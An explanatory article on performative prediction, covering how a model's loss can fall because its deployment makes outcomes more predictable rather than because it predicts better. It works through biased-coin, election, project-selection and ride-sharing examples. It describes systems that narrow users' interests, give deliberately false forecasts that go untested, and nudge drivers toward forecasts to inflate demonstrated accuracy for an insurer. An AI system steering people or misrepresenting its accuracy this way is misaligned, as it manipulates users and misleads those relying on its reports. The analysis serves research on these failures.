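# Lowering prediction loss by making outcomes easier to predict

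## What does it mean to lower prediction loss by changing the outcomes?

A recommendation system selects the articles, videos or products that each visitor to a website sees. Suppose a company scores its system only on how accurately it predicts what people will click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that such a system can improve its score either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. For example, even a crude model can predict the clicks of a reader who has started clicking only on football news.

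The company presumably wanted better predictions. But its score measures only the end result, so a point gained by narrowing readers' interests counts as much as one gained by improving the model. Krueger and colleagues call changing users this way a form of cheating in cases like news recommendation, though they stress that a predictor's effect on its own data can also be harmless or welcome.

The same possibility arises wherever people act on forecasts. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The subject is usually called performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I apologize", performs the act it mentions.

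### A loss that depends on the model twice

In machine learning, a prediction's loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Under squared loss, a common choice, a model that gives an event a probability of 0.8 has a loss of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. The model's risk is its average loss over some distribution of cases. In textbook theory, that distribution is fixed, and the goal is to find the lowest-risk model, written θ after its adjustable parameters.

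Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, drop the assumption of a fixed distribution. They introduce a distribution map, a rule D(θ) that gives the distribution of data that results when someone deploys the model θ. The quantity to minimize is then the performative risk:

PR(θ) = the expected loss of θ on data drawn from D(θ).

The model θ appears in both the loss and the distribution. Changing θ can therefore lower the risk by fitting the data better or by producing data on which the loss is smaller. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls the first mechanism learning and the second steering.

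Under the basic distribution map, deploying the same model twice yields the same data distribution both times, whatever happened in between. Real audiences are affected by earlier deployments, and some later work adds a state that carries over from one deployment to the next. The basic map is enough for the definitions below.

### Can a forecast that changes events still be right?

A forecast can make the outcome it predicts more or less likely. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's example of a self-fulfilling prediction, a platform's model predicts that a visitor will like a video, so the platform displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. Traffic forecasts can be self-negating, as when a service reports that a route is clear and drivers switch to it until it fills up. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, ties the difference to how people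 respond to one another. People join a bank run because they expect others to join, but they avoid a road if they expect others to take it.

Whether a prediction is self-fulfilling or self-negating doesn't determine whether its effect is good or bad. Krueger and colleagues mention an alarm that warns drivers of an imminent collision. When it works, the driver avoids the crash and the prediction turns out false. Scoring the alarm only on whether the predicted crashes occurred would penalize it for every crash it prevented.

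A forecast can change the outcome and still come true. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself, and such self-negating forecasts once seemed to rule out prediction in social life altogether. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts the same year, gave a formal reply. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a short, one-dimensional version of the argument. Let the forecast p and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and let R(p) be the outcome that follows when the forecaster publishes p. The outcome cannot be below the forecast at p = 0 or above it at p = 1. If R is continuous, R(p) − p must therefore equal zero for some p, and that forecast comes true.

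Suppose a candidate's share of the vote is 0.65 minus a quarter of the share the forecaster publishes, because some supporters stay home when victory looks safe. If the forecaster publishes 65 percent, the candidate gets just under 49 percent, but a forecast of 52 percent is correct because 0.65 − 0.52/4 = 0.52.

This proves that a correct forecast exists, but it doesn't show how to find it. Palacio-Vera notes that the forecaster has to know R, including how far the public will believe the announcement. In richer settings, there can also be no correct forecast to find. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) modeled market exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

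*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) addresses the search problem that the 1954 papers left open. It shows that a forecaster who can randomize between forecasts and observe the outcome after each one can efficiently find a rule that is calibrated to within a small error, meaning that events given a probability of 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. The result requires only that outcomes be bounded, and does not require continuity.

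### Correct forecasts and lowest loss

In the election example, the published number determines the result exactly, so the correct forecast has zero loss and is also the best one by any measure of accuracy. When the result also depends on chance, a correct forecast may not have the lowest loss, so researchers use a separate term for each property.

A stable point is a model that best fits the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk of all the models available. To check whether a model θ is stable, we compare it with other models on data held fixed at D(θ). Checking whether it is optimal requires evaluating each model on the data its own deployment would produce.

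Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap with a biased coin. Each person belongs to one of two types. The model forecasts a probability of ½ + θ for one type and ½ − θ for the other, and the true probabilities are ½ + μ + εθ and ½ − μ − εθ. Here μ is how much the types differ anyway, and ε is how strongly the forecast influences the event. Under squared loss the performative risk works out to

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

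The stable point is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimum is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). They are equal only when the forecast has no influence (ε = 0).

When μ and ε are both 0.2, a model trained on data from before any deployment forecasts 70 percent for the first type. Deploying it raises the true probability to 74 percent. The company retrains and forecasts 74 percent, which raises the true probability to 74.8 percent. Repeated retraining settles at the stable point of 75 percent, where the forecast matches the true probability and the loss is 0.1875. The optimal model forecasts about 83 percent for an event that then happens about 77 percent of the time. Its forecast is off by almost seven points, but its loss is lower, at 0.1833, because the higher forecast has made the event more certain.

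With ε = −0.2, the forecast is self-negating and the distortion goes the other way. The stable forecast is about 67 percent. The optimal forecast is about 64 percent, for an event with a probability of about 67 percent, because a bolder forecast would push the event back toward an even chance. A reader commenting on the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that, in the self-fulfilling case, the forecaster gains points both for accuracy and for making the outcome more predictable, so the best forecast gives up some accuracy for more predictability.

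The gap was small in the coin example, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that it stays small under certain conditions. Roughly, if the loss changes smoothly and curves strongly enough around its minimum, and a small change in the model causes only a proportionately small change in the data, then all stable points and optima lie close together.

Without such conditions, the gap can be as wide as the problem allows. Perdomo constructs a case in which the true probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50 percent and one point below any forecast over 50 percent. No single forecast matches the probability it produces, because the response jumps at 50 percent. A forecaster who mixes evenly between 50 percent and slightly more is right on average and can get arbitrarily close to calibration, but the loss is then about 0.25, the worst available. A constant forecast of 0 leads to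 an event with a probability of 1 percent and a loss of 0.01, and a constant forecast of 100 percent does equally well. Accepting an error of one percentage point therefore cuts the loss by a factor of twenty-five, almost entirely because the outcome becomes nearly certain.

All of this is hard to notice from a stable point. The current model is the best one for the data collected there, and those data generally don't show how a different model would perform after its own deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. Checking whether a model is optimal requires knowing the distribution map for models far from the one in use.

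### Three ways to change the data

The distribution map does not specify why D(θ) might differ from the old data. The possible reasons are quite different, and it matters a good deal which one applies.

Most obviously, predictions can change what people do. A visitor may click a video because the platform showed it, and a borrower may default because the bank raised the interest rate. Predictions can also change people's tastes and beliefs. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that seeing a fake news story makes it seem more accurate, which presumably makes similar stories more attractive later. People also adjust to a model on purpose. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe loan applicants who change their payment patterns because they know a model is being used to assess them.

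A model can also lower its loss by changing who is in the population, without changing any individual. In another of Krueger and colleagues' examples, an outlet that publishes inflammatory material may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. If the readers who remain are easier to predict, the average loss falls. Judged by the average alone, the model would appear to have improved, although each remaining reader might be as predictable as before.

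Finally, the model can change which outcomes are recorded. In the lending example that Kehrenberg and colleagues use, the bank grants a loan only if the predicted risk of default is below some threshold, so it never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. If the bank evaluates the model only on completed loans, a stricter threshold can lower the measured loss by removing the uncertain cases from the test, even if the applicants and their behavior stay the same.

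These can all happen at once. A news site might shift its readers' interests, lose some of the readers, and collect clicks only on the stories it chose to display. It would be impossible to tell from a fall in the measured loss alone how much each had contributed. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A bank could deal with missing outcomes by approving a few loans at random, but a similar approach would not help a site that has changed what its readers like.

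### Predicting clicks and maximizing clicks

So far, this section has considered systems graded on accuracy. Many discussions of recommendation systems instead concern a system graded on how many clicks it gets. The same framework covers both, since it allows any loss. Perdomo writes a prediction loss as (h(x) − y)², where h(x) is the forecast for a person with features x, and y is the outcome. A loss that favors a particular outcome is −y. If y is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, minimizing −y maximizes clicks.

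Maximizing clicks and minimizing prediction loss can favor opposite changes in a user's behavior. Suppose a user clicks on 2 percent of what she sees, and the model knows this. Its expected squared loss is 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02. The loss is the same for a user who clicks on 98 percent, so the two users are equally good for a system graded on prediction, though the second is far better for a click maximizer. The loss is highest, at 0.25, for a user who clicks on half. Moving someone from 2 percent to 50 percent would therefore greatly increase clicks but also raise the expected prediction loss to its maximum.

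The two objectives can also favor the same change. Raising the same person's chance of clicking from 50 percent to 98 percent improves both scores, so you could not tell from this change alone which objective had produced it. Real systems may also combine the two. For example, a model trained for accuracy may supply the forecasts, while a separate rule puts the items with the highest forecasts at the top of the page. The rule then favors clicks even though the model's training rewards only accuracy.

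Evidence that a click-maximizing system has changed its users doesn't by itself support the claim that minimizing prediction loss would change them in the same way. We also need to show that the outcomes that bring in more clicks are easier to predict.

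## Which part of the loss can fall without better prediction?

An outcome is easy to predict if the best possible forecast of it has a low loss. If a forecaster knows that a coin is fair, her best forecast is a 50 percent chance of heads, and her squared loss is 0.25 on every toss. If she knows that a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time and forecasts 90 percent, her average loss is 0.09. She knows the probability of heads in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the coins. To separate the forecaster's share of a loss from the coin's, we need a loss whose average is lowest when the forecast matches the true probability.

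### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a loss that assigns a penalty to each pair of probability forecast and outcome. The rule is proper if a forecaster can't lower her expected penalty by reporting anything other than what she believes, and strictly proper if every other report raises it. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit and proposed the squared loss.

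Some losses that look sensible are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), and the event has a probability of 70 percent. An honest forecast of 70 percent then has an expected penalty of 0.42, but a forecast of 100 percent has one of 0.30. With squared loss, the honest forecast has the lowest expected penalty. The same is true of log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Developers use log loss to train large language models.

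The expected loss under any proper rule has two parts. The first is the irreducible uncertainty, which statisticians call entropy. It is the loss that a correct forecast would have, and *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) describes it as the minimal achievable expected score. The rest is the forecast error, called divergence, which is never negative and, under a strictly proper rule, is zero only for a correct forecast.

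For an event with a true probability q and a forecast f, the expected losses are:

- squared loss: q(1 − q) + (q − f)²
- log loss: [−q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)] + [q log(q/f) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − f))]

If an outcome has probability q and the forecast is f, the expected squared loss is q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f², which equals q(1 − q) + (f − q)². The first term is the variance of the outcome, which is the irreducible uncertainty, and the second is the squared bias, which is the forecast error. With log loss, the corresponding terms are the Shannon entropy and the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If q is 0.7 and f is 0.6, the squared loss is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22 and the log loss is about 0.61 + 0.02 = 0.63, so most of the loss in this example is irreducible under either rule.

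A better forecast reduces the forecast error by moving f toward q, whereas steering changes q itself. Both measures of uncertainty are highest when q is one half and fall to zero as q approaches 0 or 1, so making an event nearly certain or nearly impossible lowers the loss of even a perfect forecaster. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) gives the example of a video platform that rewards creators for consistency, which makes the popularity of their videos more predictable.

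The uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of information. Suppose half of a site's visitors click 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent. A model that can't distinguish the two groups has to forecast 50 percent for everyone, with a loss of 0.25. If the company gives it a feature that identifies each visitor's group, the loss falls to 0.09, although no visitor has changed. This drop comes from learning, so any comparison meant to reveal steering has to keep the features the same. The word "uncertainty" can also mislead, because in the decomposition that weather forecasters use, it means the uncertainty of someone who knows only the long-run average. In this example, that is 0.25 both before and after the new feature. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends this decomposition to all proper scoring rules.

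An honest forecast is guaranteed to have the lowest expected loss only when q is the same for every forecast being compared. John McCarthy, who first stated the idea clearly in 1956, explicitly assumed that the forecaster could not influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) examines what happens without that assumption, when the forecaster can choose f partly for its effect on q.

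### The biased coin in full

We can calculate both parts of the loss exactly for Perdomo and colleagues' biased coin from the previous section. If we label the two types of people x = +1 and x = −1, the forecast is ½ + θx and the true probability is ½ + (μ + εθ)x.

For a person with x = +1, the irreducible uncertainty is (½ + μ + εθ)(½ − μ − εθ) = ¼ − (μ + εθ)². The true probability minus the forecast is μ + εθ − θ. For a person with x = −1, the two factors in the uncertainty change places and the gap changes sign, which makes no difference once it is squared. The performative risk is therefore

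PR(θ) = ¼ − (μ + εθ)² + (μ + εθ − θ)².

The term ¼ − (μ + εθ)² is the irreducible uncertainty and the last square is the forecast error.

The forecast error is zero at the stable point, θ = μ/(1 − ε). Expanding the squares gives the formula from the previous section, a parabola whose lowest point is at the optimum, θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

In this example, μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25. Before any deployment, people with x = +1 experience the event 60 percent of the time, and ordinary supervised learning on those data gives θ = 0.1. The table shows what happens to people with x = +1 when the company deploys each of the three models.

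| Model | Forecast | True probability | Irreducible uncertainty | Forecast error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised solution (θ = 0.1) | 60.0% | 62.5% | 0.2344 | 0.0006 | 0.2350 |
| Stable point (θ ≈ 0.133) | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 | 0 | 0.2322 |
| Optimum (θ = 0.2) | 70.0% | 65.0% | 0.2275 | 0.0025 | 0.2300 |

The supervised model had a loss of 0.2400 on its training data, where its forecasts were exactly right. After deployment its forecasts are 2.5 points too low, yet its loss is smaller, because the event has become more certain.

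Moving from the stable point to the optimum replaces a perfectly calibrated forecast with one that is five points too high. The forecast error rises by 0.0025, but the uncertainty falls by 0.0047, so the company's total loss falls. Anyone who saw only the total would conclude that the model had become more accurate. In this case, none of the fall comes from better prediction, because the forecast error rose. When both parts fall together, the share due to better prediction depends on the accounting method.

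With ε = −0.25, the forecast is self-negating. The supervised model again forecasts 60 percent, but the true probability is now 57.5 percent and the loss is 0.2450. The stable forecast is 58 percent, with a loss of 0.2436. The optimal forecast is 56.7 percent, which understates the true probability of 58.3 percent, and its loss is 0.2433.

### Why the best forecast is slightly wrong

If a forecast is exactly right, moving it slightly in either direction adds very little forecast error, because the error grows with the square of the miss. The uncertainty usually changes much faster. In the coin with ε = 0.25, raising the stable forecast by one point, from 63.3 to 64.3 percent, adds less than 0.0001 of forecast error and removes about 0.0007 of uncertainty. Each further point adds more error than the last, and at 70 percent a further small increase would add as much error as it removes uncertainty.

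This argument depends very little on the details of the coin example. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where only one forecast is correct and some incorrect forecast has a lower expected loss. They also show that such cases are typical. Under fairly mild conditions, if the effect of forecasts on outcomes is a smooth function drawn at random, the probability that the forecast with the lowest expected loss is correct is zero, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome zero probability.

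How wrong the best forecast can be depends on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes, how steeply uncertainty changes with the probability, and how sharply the scoring rule penalizes errors. In the coin example, the error is ε times the forecast's distance from one half, which at the optimum is 0.25 × 20 = 5 percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues often found errors of more than 5 to 10 percent in simulations with squared loss, but the setting was a toy one, so we can't infer from them how large a real forecaster's errors would be.

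Punishing inaccuracy more heavily can bring forecasts closer to the true probability, but generally doesn't make them exact. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), Chan adds an audit with an expected penalty that grows with the size of the miss. If the outcome drifts toward the forecast, as in the coin with positive ε, the forecaster still overstates probabilities above one half and understates those below it. By Chan's formula, an expected penalty of 4.5 times the squared miss would lower the best forecast for the coin from 70 to 64 percent. No such penalty, however large, would lower it all the way to 63.3 percent, because the penalty for a very small miss is always smaller than the gain in certainty. The exception is an event with a probability of exactly one half, where a small change in the probability has almost no effect on the uncertainty.

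### A false forecast that nobody tests

In the coin example, the forecaster has to accept some forecast error to make the outcome more certain. Boeken and colleagues describe a situation in which she can make it more certain without being penalized for any error. Suppose a company can pursue one of two projects. Project A has a 50 percent chance of success and project B has a 25 percent chance. The company asks for a forecast for each, picks the project with the higher forecast, and scores the forecaster only on that project.

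If she is honest, the company picks A and her expected squared loss is 0.25. If she claims that A has only a 20 percent chance, the company picks B, and its chance of success falls from 50 to 25 percent. Her forecast of 25 percent for B is exactly right, so her expected loss falls to about 0.19. Nobody tests her false forecast for A, so her record shows perfect calibration.

Since the gain comes entirely from lower uncertainty, Boeken and colleagues suggest leaving uncertainty out of the score and scoring the forecaster only on forecast error. Estimating that error requires a group of people with the same forecast, because a single outcome is compatible with almost any forecast. The estimate is the squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency, minus a correction for chance. If 65 out of 100 people with a 70 percent forecast experience the event, the squared gap is 0.0025 and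 the correction is 0.0023, which leaves an estimated error of 0.0002. The estimate is right on average but very noisy for small groups.

Under this rule, the stable forecast in the coin example has an expected penalty of zero and scores better than the 70 percent forecast. In the project example, the forecaster no longer gains by lying about A, but she doesn't lose anything either, because the company still never finds out how A would have gone.

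### Pushing behavior toward the forecast

In the cases so far, the forecast itself has changed the outcome. An online platform can also use notifications, discounts or the order of a feed to make a forecast come true after issuing it. Shmueli and Tafti (2020) analyze this strategy in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*. They don't claim new evidence that platforms use it, and their main example is fictitious.

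In the example, a ride-sharing company wants to sell an insurer forecasts of how much each driver will use its app while driving, as a measure of risk. When the insurer asks for a demonstration, the company selects a sample of drivers and forecasts their app use a week ahead. During the week, it adjusts each driver's notifications to push their app use toward the forecast, then shows the insurer how accurate the forecasts were. This could happen without anyone planning to deceive the insurer, because a program that learns by trial and error could learn which notifications work if it is rewarded for keeping behavior close to the forecasts.

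Shmueli and Tafti start from the textbook formula for the expected squared error among drivers with the same profile:

σ² + Bias² + Var.

Here σ² is the noise, meaning how much drivers with the same profile vary around their average. The bias is their average behavior minus the model's average forecast, and Var is how much the forecast would vary if the company had trained the model on a different sample. The noise is the irreducible uncertainty, and the other two terms make up the forecast error. When the company pushes behavior, the formula becomes

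σ̃² + (CATE + Bias)² + Var,

where CATE, the conditional average treatment effect, is the average change in behavior that the push causes, and σ̃² is the noise under the push.

Suppose drivers with a certain profile use the app for 10 minutes a day on average, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, and the model forecasts 14. If the training sample is large enough for Var to be negligible, the expected squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. Notifications that add 4 minutes a day cancel the bias and cut the error to 9. If they also reduce the standard deviation to 2 minutes, the error falls to 4. Notifications that add more than 8 minutes push average use more than 4 minutes above the forecast, so the error rises above 25 unless they also reduce the noise.

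Steering can therefore reduce the forecast error as well as the irreducible uncertainty, because the forecast stays at 14 minutes and the drivers move toward it. How much the company can gain this way depends on how good its model is. An accurate model has little bias to cancel, so nearly all of the remaining gain has to come from making drivers with the same profile behave more alike. If the company trained the model on very little data, the forecasts are erratic, and the company steers drivers erratically as a result.

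### Why the accuracy may not carry over

The insurer wants to use the forecasts on drivers outside the demonstration. If the company doesn't push those drivers, the expected squared error goes back to 25. The company could keep the error low by pushing every driver indefinitely, but then the insurer, which wanted to avoid risky drivers, would be paying a company that makes some drivers use their phones more at the wheel to match their forecasts.

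The coin example has the same problem. Suppose a client applies the three models from the table to people whose behavior the forecasts don't affect, so that the true probability for x = +1 stays at 60 percent. The supervised model has a loss of 0.2400, the stable one 0.2411 and the optimal one 0.2500. The ranking is now reversed, and the optimal model, which had the lowest loss on its own platform, does no better than forecasting 50 percent for everyone.

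The insurer would have trouble noticing any of this from the demonstration. To work out the error without the push, it would have to know the model's bias, the effect of the notifications, and the noise in both conditions. Shmueli and Tafti argue that an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a service, is unlikely to help. Random assignment spreads the drivers the company has pushed evenly across both groups, so the push cancels out of the comparison. The insurer needs to know the model's error on drivers nobody has pushed.

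## When does minimizing the loss favor outcomes with less variance?

Suppose a model's forecasts are exactly right for the data that its own deployment produces. Better prediction can't lower its loss any further, so only different outcomes can. Whether a small change to the model lowers the loss therefore depends only on how the change affects the irreducible uncertainty.

### The slope at a stable point

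Both parts of the loss depend on which model the company deploys, so we can write the performative risk as

PR(θ) = U(θ) + E(θ),

where U(θ) is the average irreducible uncertainty of the outcomes that follow from deploying θ, and E(θ) is the average forecast error. A model that gives the true conditional distribution has E(θ) = 0. It is also a stable point, because under a proper scoring rule no other model does better on the same data. Since the forecast error can't be negative, it is at its minimum there, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum unless that lies at the edge of the permitted range. The gradient of E, meaning its slope with respect to each of the model's parameters, is therefore zero, which leaves

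∇PR(θ) = ∇U(θ).

A small change in the model lowers the loss if it lowers the uncertainty, U. If the change has no first-order effect on U, it doesn't lower the loss to first order this way, however much it affects the outcomes in other ways. With squared loss, the forecasts only have to match the true conditional average, and U is the average variance of the outcomes around that average.

The same result follows from splitting the gradient another way. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) write the gradient as the effect of changing the model while the data stay fixed, plus the effect of changing the data while the model stays fixed. At a stable point, the first effect is zero. In *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024) give a formula for the second effect when deployment moves each data point by a known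 smooth rule. The effect is the average, over all points, of how far a point moves times how steeply its loss changes in that direction.

If every outcome rises by the same small amount, outcomes above the forecast move away from it and those below it move closer. With squared loss and a forecast equal to the average, these effects cancel. If the outcomes spread out instead, those on both sides of the forecast move away from it, so the loss rises.

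When an event either happens or doesn't, as in the biased coin example, any small change in its probability also changes the variance, unless the probability is one half. But the average of a quantity such as income or viewing time can rise while its variance stays the same.

A zero slope doesn't prove that the stable point is the best model, since a curve is also flat at its peak. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50 percent chance, and changing the forecast moves the true probability in the same direction. The slope at 50 percent is zero whether the probability moves a little or a lot, but 50 percent is the best forecast if the probability moves less than half as far as the forecast, and the worst if it moves more than half as far.

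Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the forecast error, which excludes U and its slope. For forecasts conditional on a decision, such as a separate default risk for each interest rate a bank might charge, they prove that one round of retraining under this score gives a stable and optimal model.

### Forecasts that move only the average

In the simplest location family, the outcome is y = a + εθ + noise, where θ is the forecast, ε is the strength of its influence, and the noise has mean zero and variance σ². The performative risk under squared loss is

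PR(θ) = σ² + (a + εθ − θ)².

The forecaster can't change σ². The other term is zero at θ = a/(1 − ε), which is both the stable point and the optimum. If a = 6 and ε = 0.4, the correct forecast is 10. Publishing it raises the average outcome to 10, compared with 6 for a forecast of zero, but doesn't reduce the loss below σ². If ε = 1, the average outcome is a units away from any forecast, so every forecast has the same loss. A forecast can therefore have a very large effect on people without that effect lowering its loss.

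This conclusion depends on the model being able to represent the shift. Miller and colleagues describe a stylized election model in which x stands for polling data, y is the margin of victory, and the forecast affects how many people vote. In a simple version,

y = bx + cθ + noise,

where x has mean zero and the forecast is θx. Deploying the model shifts every outcome by cθ. But the forecast has no constant term, so it can't include this shift. The performative risk is

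PR(θ) = σ² + (b − θ)²Var(x) + c²θ².

Let b, c and Var(x) all equal 1. On any fixed set of data, the best slope is 1, because the shift is then a constant that no slope on x can account for. This is the stable point. Deploying it shifts every outcome by 1, and the forecasts include none of that shift, so its loss is σ² + 1. The optimum is θ = ½. Its slope is too low by ½, which adds ¼ to the loss, and it shifts the outcomes by only ½, which adds another ¼. The total is σ² + ½.

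The irreducible uncertainty is σ² in both cases, so the entire gain comes from lower forecast error. The optimal model achieves this lower error only after its own deployment has changed the data. On the data that the stable model produces, the optimal model's loss would be σ² + 1.25, higher than the stable model's.

Adding an intercept, a constant that the model can add to every forecast, removes the incentive to steer. If the intercept doesn't shift the data, a model with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 1 is exactly right, has a loss of σ², and is both stable and optimal. The original model gained from steering only because it couldn't represent a pattern in the data. When retraining settles on a model with a higher loss than some other model, the other model might have a lower loss because it makes the outcomes less variable, or only because it avoids creating a pattern that neither model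 can represent. Adding the missing term to the model would show which explanation is right.

### Forecasts that change the spread

A more flexible model doesn't solve the problem if the forecast affects how much outcomes vary. Suppose a video site forecasts how many minutes a visitor will watch per day. The average is 10 minutes whatever the forecast, but a higher forecast leads the site to offer longer videos, which some visitors finish and others abandon. Say the standard deviation of viewing time is half the forecast.

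This is a scale family, in which outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance ε²θ². Here, μ = 10 and ε = 0.5. Miller and colleagues analyze this family with half the squared loss, so that

PR(θ) = ½ε²θ² + ½(μ − θ)².

The first term is the irreducible uncertainty and the second is the forecast error. The stable point is θ = μ, and the optimum is θ = μ/(1 + ε²).

| Model | Forecast | True average | Standard deviation | Irreducible uncertainty | Forecast error | Loss |
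|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable point | 10 | 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Optimum | 8 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The optimal forecast is two minutes too low, but it reduces the loss by a fifth because visitors' times vary less. If a higher forecast reduced the spread instead, the optimal forecast would be too high. The stable forecast is 10 minutes however strongly forecasts affect the spread.

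Letting the model report the spread as well as the average wouldn't help. If the true spread still depends only on the forecast average, the best normal forecast under log loss has the same average of 8 minutes. Its standard deviation is about 4.5 minutes, higher than the true 4, because its average is wrong.

In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, steering doesn't require any forecast error. Each person has a positive feature x, and the model forecasts θx. The outcome follows an exponential distribution with mean θx, so its standard deviation is also θx. Whatever positive θ the company picks, the forecasts match the true averages, and retraining on the resulting data returns the same θ. Every model is therefore stable. With half the squared loss, the performative risk is

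PR(θ) = ½θ²E[x²],

where E[x²] is the average of x². All of this loss is irreducible uncertainty, and the only way to lower it is to lower θ. The optimum is θ = 0, where the model forecasts zero for everyone and every outcome is zero.

Miller and colleagues mention a partly similar real situation, in which a student who is expected to do badly on an exam stops studying and then does badly. If exam scores followed the exponential model exactly, the forecaster with the lowest loss would predict a score of zero for every student, and would be right. Comparing forecasts with average outcomes would never reveal a problem as the forecasts fell toward zero, because they would match those averages at every step.

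### Effects that arrive after the test

In these examples, people react to a forecast before the company tests it. If a company updates its forecasts quickly, the test may come first. A single forecast then can't affect the outcome it is tested on, so an honest forecast gives the lowest expected loss. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* that honest forecasts are no longer best when the company minimizes its loss over more than one period.

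Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance today, which is also its usual chance. Tomorrow's chance will be a weighted average, with 30 percent of the weight on today's forecast and 70 percent on the usual chance. If the company forecasts 70 percent today, tomorrow's chance will also be 70 percent. But if tomorrow's loss counts nine-tenths as much as today's, the best forecast for today is about 76 percent by Tsoy and colleagues' formula. This forecast adds about 0.0035 to today's loss, but it raises tomorrow's chance to almost 72 percent, which lowers tomorrow's loss by about 0.0074, or 0.0066 after discounting. If the process ends tomorrow, the company will forecast honestly then, since there is no later period to influence. If the process goes on forever, the distortion never disappears.

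Tsoy and colleagues study only yes-or-no events whose probability responds linearly to the forecast. They expect the preference for less uncertain outcomes to hold in other settings, because the loss splits into error and uncertainty for a broad class of distributions. But the preference also requires that forecasts can change the uncertainty. In the location family the loss splits in the same way, but forecasts can't change the uncertainty, so steering outcomes doesn't help lower the loss.

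### When is the best model easy to find?

Even if some other model would have a lower loss, the company may not be able to find it. It can usually observe the loss only for models it has deployed, so a natural method is to deploy slightly different models and keep moving in whichever direction lowers the loss. This works reliably if the performative risk is convex, meaning its graph is shaped like a bowl, because the search then can't get stuck at a model that is better than similar models but worse than some distant one.

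Tsoy and colleagues' model shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose an event would have a 60 percent chance without any influence, and its actual chance is 0.6 times the forecast plus 0.4 times that uninfluenced chance. An honest forecast of 60 percent has a squared loss of 0.24. A forecast of 100 percent raises the actual chance to 84 percent and has the lowest available loss, 0.16. But the loss peaks at a forecast of 30 percent, so a company that started at 20 percent and lowered its loss in small steps would end at 0 percent, with a loss of 0.24, and never reach the better forecast of 100 percent.

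Using a loss that is convex for fixed data, such as squared loss, doesn't prevent this. Miller and colleagues add a condition on the distribution map, which they call mixture dominance. Given two models, the company could deploy a compromise halfway between them to everyone, or deploy each model to half of the population. Mixture dominance requires any fixed model to have at least as high a loss on the mixed population as on the compromise population. The same must hold for every other weighting of the two models.

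Suppose one model leaves outcomes unchanged and another raises them all by 2. In a location family, the compromise raises them all by 1. The mixed population has the same average outcome as the compromise population but more spread, so a loss that is convex in the outcome, such as squared loss, is at least as high for the mixed population, and mixture dominance holds. It also holds for yes-or-no events whose probability is linear in θ, because the mixed and compromise populations are then identical.

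Mixture dominance makes the loss convex in the model that shapes the data, as long as the model being scored stays fixed. The loss can still be non-convex when both models change together. For example, −uv is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, but when u = v it becomes −u², which is concave.

To rule this out, Miller and colleagues also limit how strongly the model can influence the data. Their theorem uses three numbers:

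- ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map: changing θ by one unit moves the data by at most ε on average, using the smallest movement that turns one distribution into the other.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as a function of θ on fixed data.
- β is the most that the slope of the loss in θ can change when a data point moves by one unit.

If mixture dominance holds, the curvature of the performative risk is at least γ − 2εβ, so the risk is convex whenever

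ε ≤ γ/(2β).

If a model forecasts a single number under squared loss, γ and β are equal and the threshold is ½. The event with a 60 percent chance had a sensitivity of 0.6, which is above this threshold.

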